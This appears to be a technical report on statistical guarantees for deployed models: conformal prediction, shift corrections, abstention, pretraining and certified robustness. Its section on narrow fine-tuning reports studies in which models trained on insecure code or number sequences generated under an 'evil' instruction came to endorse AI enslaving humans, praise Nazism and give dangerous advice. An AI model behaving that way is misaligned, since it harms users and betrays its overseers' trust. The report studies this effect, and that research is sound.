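Prediction sets and abstention can guarantee an error rate, but only on average and only for the population that supplied the calibration data. A prediction set is a list of labels, such as "flu or pneumonia", and its coverage is the probability that the list contains the true label. Conformal prediction can give any model's sets a coverage of at least 90%, however poor the model, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs can't do. If the population changes, every known way to restore the guarantee needs some information about the new population. A model can also abstain on difficult cases, which lowers its error rate on the rest but sometimes leaves very few cases answered.

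### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

1. Train a model on one part of the data and set aside $n$ labelled cases for calibration.
2. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to $y$.
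3. Compute the score of each calibration case with its true label. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, with $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
4. For a new case, list every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.85, each prediction set contains every diagnosis with a predicted probability of at least 15%. A patient whose predicted probabilities are 60% for flu, 25% for a cold and 10% for pneumonia gets the set {flu, cold}.

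The proof of coverage assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Because the model never saw the calibration cases in training, the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. Suppose that no two are equal. The score of the new case's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is at most $\hat q$ exactly when its rank is at most $k$, so

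$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the true label})=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

For 19 cases this is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Ties can only raise it, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. With fewer than nine cases, $k$ would exceed $n$, and the set would have to contain every label.

The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. Even if the model's scores are random noise, the prediction sets reach 90% coverage by being large random lists, whereas a good model reaches the same coverage with small sets.

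Prediction sets are also closely related to credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) start from each label's conformal p-value, which is the share of the $n+1$ scores that are at least as high as the label's own. The prediction set contains the labels with a p-value above $\alpha$. After raising the highest p-value to 1, they treat the p-values as plausibilities, which define a credal set. The widest probability interval that this credal set gives any event has a width equal to the second-largest p-value. If one patient's labels have p-values of 1, 0.30 and 0.04 and another's have 1, 0.06 and 0.04, both patients get two-label prediction sets at $\alpha=0.05$, but the widths are 0.30 and 0.06. In classification experiments, such measures often ranked uncertain cases better than set size did. When the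 prediction is a number rather than a class, Chau and colleagues prove that common constructions give every input the same credal set, so the widths cannot show which inputs are more uncertain.

### The cost of a small calibration set

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new patients. A clinic has only one calibration set, which may give a threshold that is too low.

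For each calibration score, the share of the population with a lower score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage that the clinic actually gets is the $k$-th smallest of these shares, so it follows a Beta$(k,\,n+1-k)$ distribution. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) points out that this distribution depends only on $n$ and $\alpha$, so a developer can use it to choose the size of the calibration set in advance.

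With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. About 42% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and 8% give coverage below 80%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution and does not control its lower tail. The standard deviation falls to 2.1 points with 199 cases and 0.7 with 1,999.

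A clinic that wants to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90% can choose a higher threshold, but it needs at least 29 cases. If it uses the highest score among 29 cases as the threshold, the chance that coverage is below 90% is $0.9^{29}$, or just under 5%. With 19 cases, that chance is 13.5% even at the highest score.

### Average coverage and group coverage

Suppose the prediction sets at clinic A contain the right diagnosis for 95% of young patients and 45% of old ones. Since 90% of its patients are young, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, and a 90% guarantee holds. At clinic B, where half of the patients are old, the same rates for young and old patients give an average of 70%.

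Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score above tends to cover hard groups too little and easy groups too much. They describe an alternative score that adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate label.

A more direct remedy is to calibrate each age group separately. Average coverage is then at least 90% in each group, and also at clinic B if patients of the same age group are alike at the two clinics. But if A calibrates on 200 patients, only 20 of them are old, so the coverage for old patients still has a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points.

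Splitting patients into ever smaller groups doesn't guarantee coverage for each individual. Without further assumptions, no method can ensure 90% coverage for every possible patient record unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful.

### Repairs for a changed population

For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration score the importance weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. The threshold is the lowest score $t$ at which

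$$\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w(x_i)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)+w(x_{\text{new}})\Big].$$

This restores average coverage to 90% if the labelling rule is the same in both populations and the weights are correct. The theorem, as *KMM-CP* (2026) restates it, also requires that every kind of input encountered in use could have occurred in the calibration data.

The new patient's weight matters when data are scarce. Suppose A calibrates on 18 young and 2 old patients. Their weights for clinic B add up to 20, and a new old patient adds 5, which is 20% of the total. The calibration scores hold only the other 80%, less than the required 90%, so the set for every old patient must list all the diagnoses. With 180 young and 20 old patients, the new patient's share is only 2.4%, and the threshold is finite. Coverage still varies more than it would without weights, because weighting reduces the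 effective sample size, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) deals with this variation by raising the target level by an explicit amount, so that the coverage holds with high confidence for the calibration set at hand, even with estimated weights. It also criticises older bounds that depend on the largest weight. In its example, a small group that makes up roughly 1 in 2,000 calibration cases but 1 in 100 cases in use has a weight of about 21, and everyone else has a weight of about 0.99. A bound based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller, although by the formula for effective sample size these weights reduce it by only about a sixth.

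If the labelling rule may also have changed, importance weights are not enough. Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, instead let the developer choose a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data, with lower weights for cases that seem less relevant. In the form given by *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the result is

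$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\,\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z^i),$$

where $Z$ is the whole sequence of cases and $Z^i$ is the same sequence after case $i$ and the new case swap places.

Suppose clinic B calibrates on 200 patients from A and 100 of its own. The distance is 0.4 for each patient from A and zero for each patient from B. With equal weights, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 63%. If each patient from A gets a weight of 0.1, it falls only to about 83%. The inequality holds for any kind of shift, but calculating the guarantee requires knowing the distances. These weights limit the damage from irrelevant cases, whereas importance weights correct the bias.

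Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop assumptions about the distribution altogether, but need to learn the true label after each prediction. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set at time $t$ missed the true label and 0 otherwise. The method then updates the error level it uses:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next set, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ slightly, which narrows it. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every label and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and always misses. $\alpha_t$ therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates shows that the average miss rate over $T$ cases differs from $\alpha$ by exactly $|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|/(\gamma T)$. With a target of 10%, a step size $\gamma$ of 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the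 difference is at most 1.9 percentage points, however the data change.

This guarantee covers only the average error rate. A system that missed 40% of cases in a 100-day crisis and 6.7% on the other 900 days would also average 10%. A larger step size speeds up adaptation but makes the prediction sets erratic. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore adjust the step size over time and prove guarantees for every time interval of a given length. Adaptation can still be slow, which *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes to the way most methods train and update their models.

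### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Its precision is the share of its answers that are right, and its answer rate is the share of cases it answers. (Papers on the subject usually call the answer rate "coverage", which is not the same as the coverage of a prediction set.)

A developer can certify the precision by testing the finished system on fresh cases and applying the binomial limit for held-out tests to the ones it answers. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answered cases are needed to certify 90% precision with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing the test. If the true error rate on answered cases is 5%, a single guarantee takes 179 cases. Guarantees for 50 groups at once take 450 cases per group, or 13,407 if the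 true error rate is 9%. Clinic A cannot certify 90% precision separately for its 20 old patients, because the upper limit on their error rate would be 14% even if the system made no mistakes.

Merging groups helps, but a merged group may have no practical meaning. On one dataset of user requests, restricting merges to groups within the same scenario lowered the certified answer rate by 17 to 25 percentage points. Raising the precision target can lower the rate even more. On a language model's tool calls, the method certified 79% of the traffic at a target of 80%, but only 17% at 90%.

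Priye and colleagues also tested whether a certificate still holds when the population changes. Their classifiers sorted users' requests by purpose and were supposed to abstain on requests outside their scope. In one set of tests, they raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which is a label shift. In another, they turned a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors without altering the inputs, which is a concept shift.

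| Change | Repair | Precision | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | None | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift, 10% severity | New labels | No certificate | 0% |

Label shift can therefore be corrected, but the system leaves many requests unanswered. With exact weights, it answers roughly 455 of 1,000 requests and gets about 30 of them wrong. With estimated weights, it answers about 687 and gets about 91 wrong, which misses the 90% target.

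Under the concept shift, the inputs have the same distribution as before, so every weight based on them equals 1 and corrects nothing. Only new labels can reveal the change, and detection is slow. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a shift of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time, and the system keeps answering while the shift goes undetected. The researchers constructed these shifts, so the figures don't show how often such changes occur.

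### Stress tests on medical summaries

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar guarantees to medical summaries written by a language model. The system flags two kinds of sentence for a clinician to check: summary sentences that the source may not support, and important source sentences that the summary may have left out.

For unsupported sentences, the target was that at most 15% of documents should contain one that the system failed to flag. The calibration rule extends the counting argument for prediction sets. If $m$ of the $n$ calibration documents fail at some threshold, the threshold is acceptable when $(m+1)/(n+1)\le 0.15$, which allows two failures in 19 documents. For omissions, the system keeps the average share it fails to flag to at most 15%, with 95% confidence. This takes at least 19 documents, because $0.85^{19}$ is just under 5%.

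When the calibration and test documents came from the same collection, both guarantees held on average across all five collections. Failure rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% for unsupported sentences and from 2.0% to 10.4% for omissions.

Bedi and colleagues then deliberately broke the assumption by applying each collection's omission thresholds to the other four. The failure rate stayed within the 15% target in 19 of the 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. This offers limited reassurance, because the original thresholds had kept failures well below the target, and that margin absorbed much of the shift. Thresholds for unsupported sentences had less margin. On one hospital's discharge summaries, calibrating on short documents and testing on long ones raised the failure rate to 17.5%. Long documents have more sentences, so the system is more likely to miss at least one unsupported sentence.

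Changing who defined an error mattered more than changing the documents. The calibration labels came from another language model, GPT-5. On 15 doctor–patient conversations, the share of omissions left unflagged was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by another's. The sample is small, but weighting the documents differently cannot fix this kind of disagreement over labels.

A valid guarantee can also be useless if the system meets it by flagging or rejecting too much. With a small open model as the judge, the system met the target for unsupported sentences by flagging every sentence. Abstaining on whole summaries also met the target, but rejected 28% to 84% of them. Flagging individual sentences with the main judge marked only 8% to 24% of the text.

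### Learning with rejection

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues introduced PQ learning in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). They proved that unlabelled inputs from the new population can be enough to guarantee an error rate, whatever their distribution, if the model may reject some of them. The learner needs to see the new inputs as a batch, because a group can be suspicious even if each input looks normal, as when a spammer sends a thousand copies of one image that the filter misjudges.

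The Rejectron algorithm first trains a model $h$ that makes no errors on the training data. It then searches the same model class for another model that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs. It rejects the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest until it finds no such model.

The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and therefore agrees with $h$ on all the training data. If $h$'s errors on accepted inputs made up more than $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the true rule would be a model of the kind the search looks for, so the search could not have ended. Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so it rarely rejects other inputs from the same population.

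In the earlier example, the training hospital had only healthy patients with blood values up to 90. Rejectron would reject every new patient with a higher value, so it would avoid errors on those patients only by making no predictions for them.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. For models based on weighted sums of 10 measurements, a million labelled examples and a million new inputs ensure, with 95% confidence, that wrong answers make up at most 7.2% of new cases and that the model rejects at most 3.6% of the training population. With 10,000 of each, the limit on wrong answers is about 60%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slow improvement, in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, is unavoidable in general. No kind of patient is more than five times as common at clinic B as at clinic A, so a model that rejects 3.6% of patients at A rejects at most 18% at B.

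As with testable learning, the guarantee fails if no rule in the class labels both populations correctly. When the best rule is wrong for a small share $\eta$ of cases in both populations, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below some multiple of $\sqrt\eta$.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest known bound for cases where even the best rule in the class makes errors. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time in each population and the model may reject 10% of the training population, wrong answers make up at most about 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1 = 21% of new cases.

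They also made the computation much faster when the training inputs have a known, well-behaved distribution. Rejectron must repeatedly find the best model in the class, which can be intractable even for simple classes. The new method looks for a polynomial whose average over the new inputs with a given predicted label is much larger than its average over the training inputs with that label. It then rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest and repeats. For formulas made of "and" clauses joined by "or", with uniformly distributed training inputs, its running time nearly matches the known one for learning without shift. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, where a system that imitates an expert can stop partway.

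Rejections can cause harm if they fall mainly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classify gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training photographs showed mostly light-skinned people. They advise against using PQ learning there and recommend collecting a more diverse training set, even if it costs more, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

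## Does pretraining remove the small-sample problem?

Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs for a new task if the pretraining data suit it. It doesn't by itself close the shift gap, and the developer still needs just as many cases to test the finished model. It also brings a new problem, because a small, narrow training set can change a pretrained model's answers to unrelated questions.

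The no-free-lunch theorem means that a learner needs some preference among models in advance, which earlier data can supply but a small sample can't. The bound for a finite list of models shows roughly how much this can help. Suppose a clinic has 20 labelled patients and chooses among a million rules, one of which is perfect. With 95% confidence, the error rate of a rule that fits all 20 is below 84%. If earlier data have already cut the list to ten rules, the limit falls to 26%. But the perfect rule has to be among those ten, because adding patients can't restore a rule that the earlier data excluded.

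Testing gets no such help, because the limits for held-out tests are the same for a pretrained model as for any other.

### Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network on examples of the new task, so the weights start from useful values instead of random ones. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* notes that fine-tuned models for medical images and text often need fewer labelled cases and perform as well as or better than models built for one task. Pretrained models for tables had no such advantage over established machine learning in the paper's own clinical comparison.

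In-context learning leaves the weights alone. A user puts ten labelled patient notes into a language model's prompt, followed by an unlabelled one, and the model continues the pattern. Ten examples would be far too few to learn diagnosis from nothing, but they can be enough to pick out a task that the model can already do. Suppose that two readings of the task are equally plausible at first, and that each label would have a probability of 90% under one reading and 50% under the other. After ten examples the odds are 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. (This is an idealised calculation, and a real model need not weigh the evidence so well.)

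### TabPFN

With language models, nobody can write down the preferences that pretraining supplied. TabPFN, a network for ordinary tables of data, is easier to analyse because its developers generated all of its pretraining data themselves. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe the process:

1. Choose a table's size, number of columns and difficulty at random.
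2. Draw a random causal graph, in which some quantities determine others through small neural networks, decision trees or sorting into categories, with added noise.
3. Feed random numbers into the start of the graph, once for each row of the table.
4. Pick some of the quantities as features and one as the label, then add common defects such as missing values.
5. Hide some of the labels and train the network to predict them from the rest of the table.

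The researchers repeated this for about 100 million tables, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. After that, the network's weights stay fixed. For a real problem, the developer gives the network the labelled rows and the new rows together, and it returns its predictions in one pass.

The first four steps define a prior over mechanisms $\phi$ that could have produced a table. Given a labelled table $D$ and a new case $x$, the Bayesian prediction averages over the mechanisms, with more weight on those that explain $D$ well:

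$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi,\qquad p(\phi\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\phi)\,p(\phi).$$

The network's training loss is the average of $-\ln q(y\mid x,D)$ over the synthetic tables, where $q$ is the network's prediction. This average is lowest when $q$ equals the Bayesian prediction, so a large enough network with enough training should come close to that prediction without computing the integral, at least on tables like the synthetic ones.

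For example, suppose the prior generates tables that contain only labels, and each table's rate of illness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Among synthetic tables with 4 ill patients in 20, the next patient is ill in 5/22 of cases, or about 23%. Any other prediction has a higher average loss, so the network learns to predict 23% without being given the formula.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets, all with at most 10,000 rows and 500 features. They compared it with methods including linear models, ordinary neural networks and the tree-based methods that had dominated such problems for 20 years. On the classification datasets, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed all the other methods, even when those methods had been tuned for four hours. With default settings, its normalised AUC averaged 0.939, compared with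 0.752 for CatBoost, the best tree-based method.

That difference may be smaller than it looks, because the normalised scale gives the best method on each dataset a 1 and the worst a 0. On a dataset where the AUCs run from 0.90 to 0.92, a normalised lead of 0.187 is an AUC difference of less than 0.004. TabPFN with half of the training rows did as well as default CatBoost with all of them, which matters more for small samples.

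The newest version, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features. Its slowest and most accurate variant ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and beat the best method without pretraining on 96% of the train–test splits. These are the company's own tests, and outside results for the previous version, TabPFN-3, are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with the tree-based method XGBoost on eight clinical tables, and each is ahead on four. TabPFN-3's lead on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) is within the variation between runs, but its deficits on two sets of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792) are larger than that variation.

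### When the data do not match the prior

Suppose the synthetic tables in the simple example only had illness rates between 0 and 10%. If 4 of 20 patients are ill, the best prediction under that prior is 8%. If 400 of 2,000 are ill, the true rate is almost certainly near 20%, but the best prediction is still just under 10%, because no amount of data can move a prediction outside the range the prior allows.

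TabPFN's prior is much broader, so real failures are probably subtler than this. If a real table resembles none of the synthetic ones, the network's output may also be far from the Bayesian prediction, because the network was never trained on such tables.

Shift is one way real data can depart from the prior. If the labelled and hidden rows of every synthetic table come from the same mechanism in the same way, the network learns to predict as if $P$ and $Q$ were equal. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested how much this matters on 142 datasets, some with random test rows, some with test rows from a later period, and some with test rows from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. Pretrained models clearly beat all others on half of the datasets and tied for first on another 20%. They tended to do relatively badly when a dataset had more than 100,000 training rows or when its test rows came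 from new groups. Some of the researchers also build TabPFN, which makes the unfavourable results for pretrained models more credible. The benchmark left out datasets with fewer than 100 training rows, so it does not measure learning from tens of examples.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how much performance nine pretrained models lost on data unlike their training data. The AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The largest losses were in predicting lead in children's blood, where the training and test households differed in poverty. The models that did best in familiar conditions also tended to do best in new ones. But the study tested only pretrained models, so it can't show whether pretraining made the losses smaller.

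Prior Labs responded by building shift into the prior, so that in some of TabPFN-3.5's synthetic tables the test rows come from a different group than the training rows. On *Beyond IID*'s datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals when the test groups were new. However, on some of these datasets the company also gave its models the group identifier, which the benchmark normally removes. The approach is promising, but Zhou's objection to simulating change still applies, because the designers need a rough idea of what will change.

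Pretraining can help with a shift in another way if the earlier data cover the new population. A model pretrained on records from many hospitals may have learned a good deal about old patients even if clinic A has none. Clinic B still has to test it on its own patients.

### When a narrow sample teaches too much

Many rules usually fit a small training set, and the pretrained model's existing tendencies determine which one it learns. Sometimes that rule is far broader than the developer intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new coding requests. But when asked ordinary questions, it also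 began to say that AI should enslave humans, praise Nazi ideology and give dangerous advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

After fine-tuning, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none before. The rate depends heavily on which questions are used. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the original rate on 48 pre-registered questions was only 6%. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate reached about 50%.

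Fine-tuning on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. These controls suggest that the insecure code itself was not the cause. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the intention that the answers imply.

Training data can look even more harmless and still produce misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 14,927 of the sequences with the instruction removed. This model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data. Models fine-tuned on numbers from an ordinary or a helpful assistant gave almost none. The sequences generated under the evil instruction often contained numbers with bad associations, such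 as 666, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment can pass through number sequences even after such numbers have been filtered out. In that study, the numbers came from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, caused emergent misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health examples or three-quarters of the code examples were bad. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers from a misaligned GPT-4o from over 10% to 0.1%. Correct health advice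 reduced it to 0.5%, even though training on insecure code had caused the misalignment.

The unwanted generalisation need not be harmful. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work in which training on outdated bird names shifted the identity a model adopts. It also cites an objection to this line of research, that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic and experimenters should mix in ordinary data.

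*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle, which is another reason for caution about how general it is. In its experiments, too, a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and, for 12 of the datasets, trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. It then tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items on the subject of the training data. The score is the rise in bad behaviour divided by the largest possible rise, so going from 20% to 60% scores 0.5.

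The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, while the controls stayed near zero. The highest and lowest scores are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes, and the fine-tuning method could reach only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Each combination had a single training run. Perhaps most surprisingly, the insecure code that started the research produced an average misalignment rate of zero across these eight models on the original eight questions, though it did increase discrimination. The effect is real, but a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one model will hold for another.

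### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters, or personas, that a model learns from web text in pretraining, including villains and sarcastic advisers as well as helpful experts. On their account, fine-tuning on bad car advice makes a villain more prominent because a villain is more likely to give such advice, and the villain's other habits then appear too. To test this, they broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features and compared them before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which responds to speech by morally dubious characters, was more active in every misaligned model. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in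 four open models, with misalignment rates of up to 62%, and traces the features to web documents about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for this structure before any fine-tuning, in a single model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded which directions of its internal activity changed. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. This is strong causal evidence, but the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the result doesn't isolate what makes the training generalise beyond that task. Nadaf's own runs also failed to reproduce the most important control.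 Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Telling a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as medical advice as computer code, cut the misalignment rate by about half. The correlation may somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because Li and colleagues grouped neighbouring prompts and reported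 the network layer where it was strongest. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to lie closer to the training data in three of the four datasets.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2025) expresses a simpler idea in its title, that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can be at most part of the explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the effect at a higher rate in a model with no safety training than in its safety-trained version.

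The persona and closeness accounts are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Closeness may determine which prompts the fine-tuning affects, and a persona may determine what the model then says. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a prompt before fine-tuning helps predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards, which is consistent with both accounts. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open because supporters of the two accounts have tested them on different models and data. On either account, the fine-tuning data alone don't determine what the model learns.

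### Contamination

Pretraining makes it harder to say what a model's training distribution is. A question about world domination is far outside a set of coding requests, but it is not outside the pretraining data, because stories about world domination are common on the web. Vetter and colleagues could trace features to particular kinds of document because they had an open collection to search, which most users of a commercial model don't have.

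Not knowing what was in the pretraining data also makes test scores less trustworthy. If the data included test questions, which researchers call contamination, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose the data included 30% of a test's questions, and the model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others. It scores 70.5%, which is 10.5 points too high as a forecast for new questions, and the bounds for held-out tests no longer apply. A test of distribution shift can fail in the same way if the pretraining data included the "new" hospital's published images.

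Contamination affects research on narrow fine-tuning too. Domingues and colleagues took their test items from established benchmarks and can't rule out that the eight models had already seen them. They suggest rewording the items to check whether the results depend on memorised phrasing.

Synthetic pretraining avoids the direct form of the problem because the training data contains no real tables, as Hollmann and colleagues point out. This holds only for purely synthetic versions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists another version, Real-TabPFN, that was trained further on real tables. An indirect form of the problem can remain. *Beyond IID* found that pretrained models did badly on new groups, and Prior Labs then adjusted its prior to produce data with new groups and reported better results on the same benchmark. This is a sensible way to improve a model,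 but it means the benchmark is no longer fully independent of the model.

The safest test cases for a clinic are its own unpublished patient records from after the model's release. They can't have been in the pretraining data, and they come from the population on which the clinic will use the model.

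## What does a robustness guarantee promise for a deployed system?

A robustness guarantee promises that a system will keep some property while certain conditions hold, and promises nothing otherwise. Anyone relying on one needs to know the property, the conditions, the confidence that the property holds under them, and the evidence that the conditions hold in use. Mathematics and testing can settle the first three. The evidence has to come from the place where the system will work, and it is usually the weakest of the four.

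Clinic A tested its model on 200 new patients and found 8 errors. The property guaranteed is an error rate below about 7%, the condition is that patients are random draws from A's population, and the confidence is 95%. If clinic B adopts the model, the 11% error rate there doesn't contradict the guarantee, because B's patients aren't random draws from A's population.

### A certified radius

Attackers can often change a network's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Randomised smoothing rules this out within a certain distance of a given image. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network $f$ and returns the most common answer:

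$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\epsilon)=c\big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose that $f$ gives the most common answer with probability at least $p_A$, which is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that $g$ then gives the same answer for every altered image $x+\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof uses the network that would be easiest to fool. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this network gives the original answer on one side of a flat boundary and a different answer on the other. Moving the image by $\delta$ straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of the original answer from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays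 above one half until $\|\delta\|_2$ reaches $R$.

The system has to estimate $p_A$ from a finite number of noisy copies. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and 10,000 copies all get the same answer, the limit for error-free tests puts $p_A$ above 99.97% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.86. If a million copies all got the same answer, the radius would rise only to 1.13.

On ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network gave a correct answer with a radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the test images. That radius is small for images of the size they used, which have about 150,000 pixel values. Brightening each value by 10 levels on the usual scale of 255 would leave the picture looking almost the same, but it is a change of about 15, or 30 times the radius. A chest X-ray from a new type of scanner would typically differ by far more.

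The certificate for a single image needs no assumption about where the image came from, so it is as valid at clinic B as at clinic A. But it guarantees only that the answer is stable, and an X-ray that the network misreads can have a large radius. The 95% confidence covers the random noise, not the choice of patients. The 49% figure is an average over one collection of images, so it can have a shift gap like any other accuracy figure. To use the certificate, a developer has to show that disturbances will stay within the radius, which may be realistic for sensor noise but not for a new kind of input.

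### The W-shaped process

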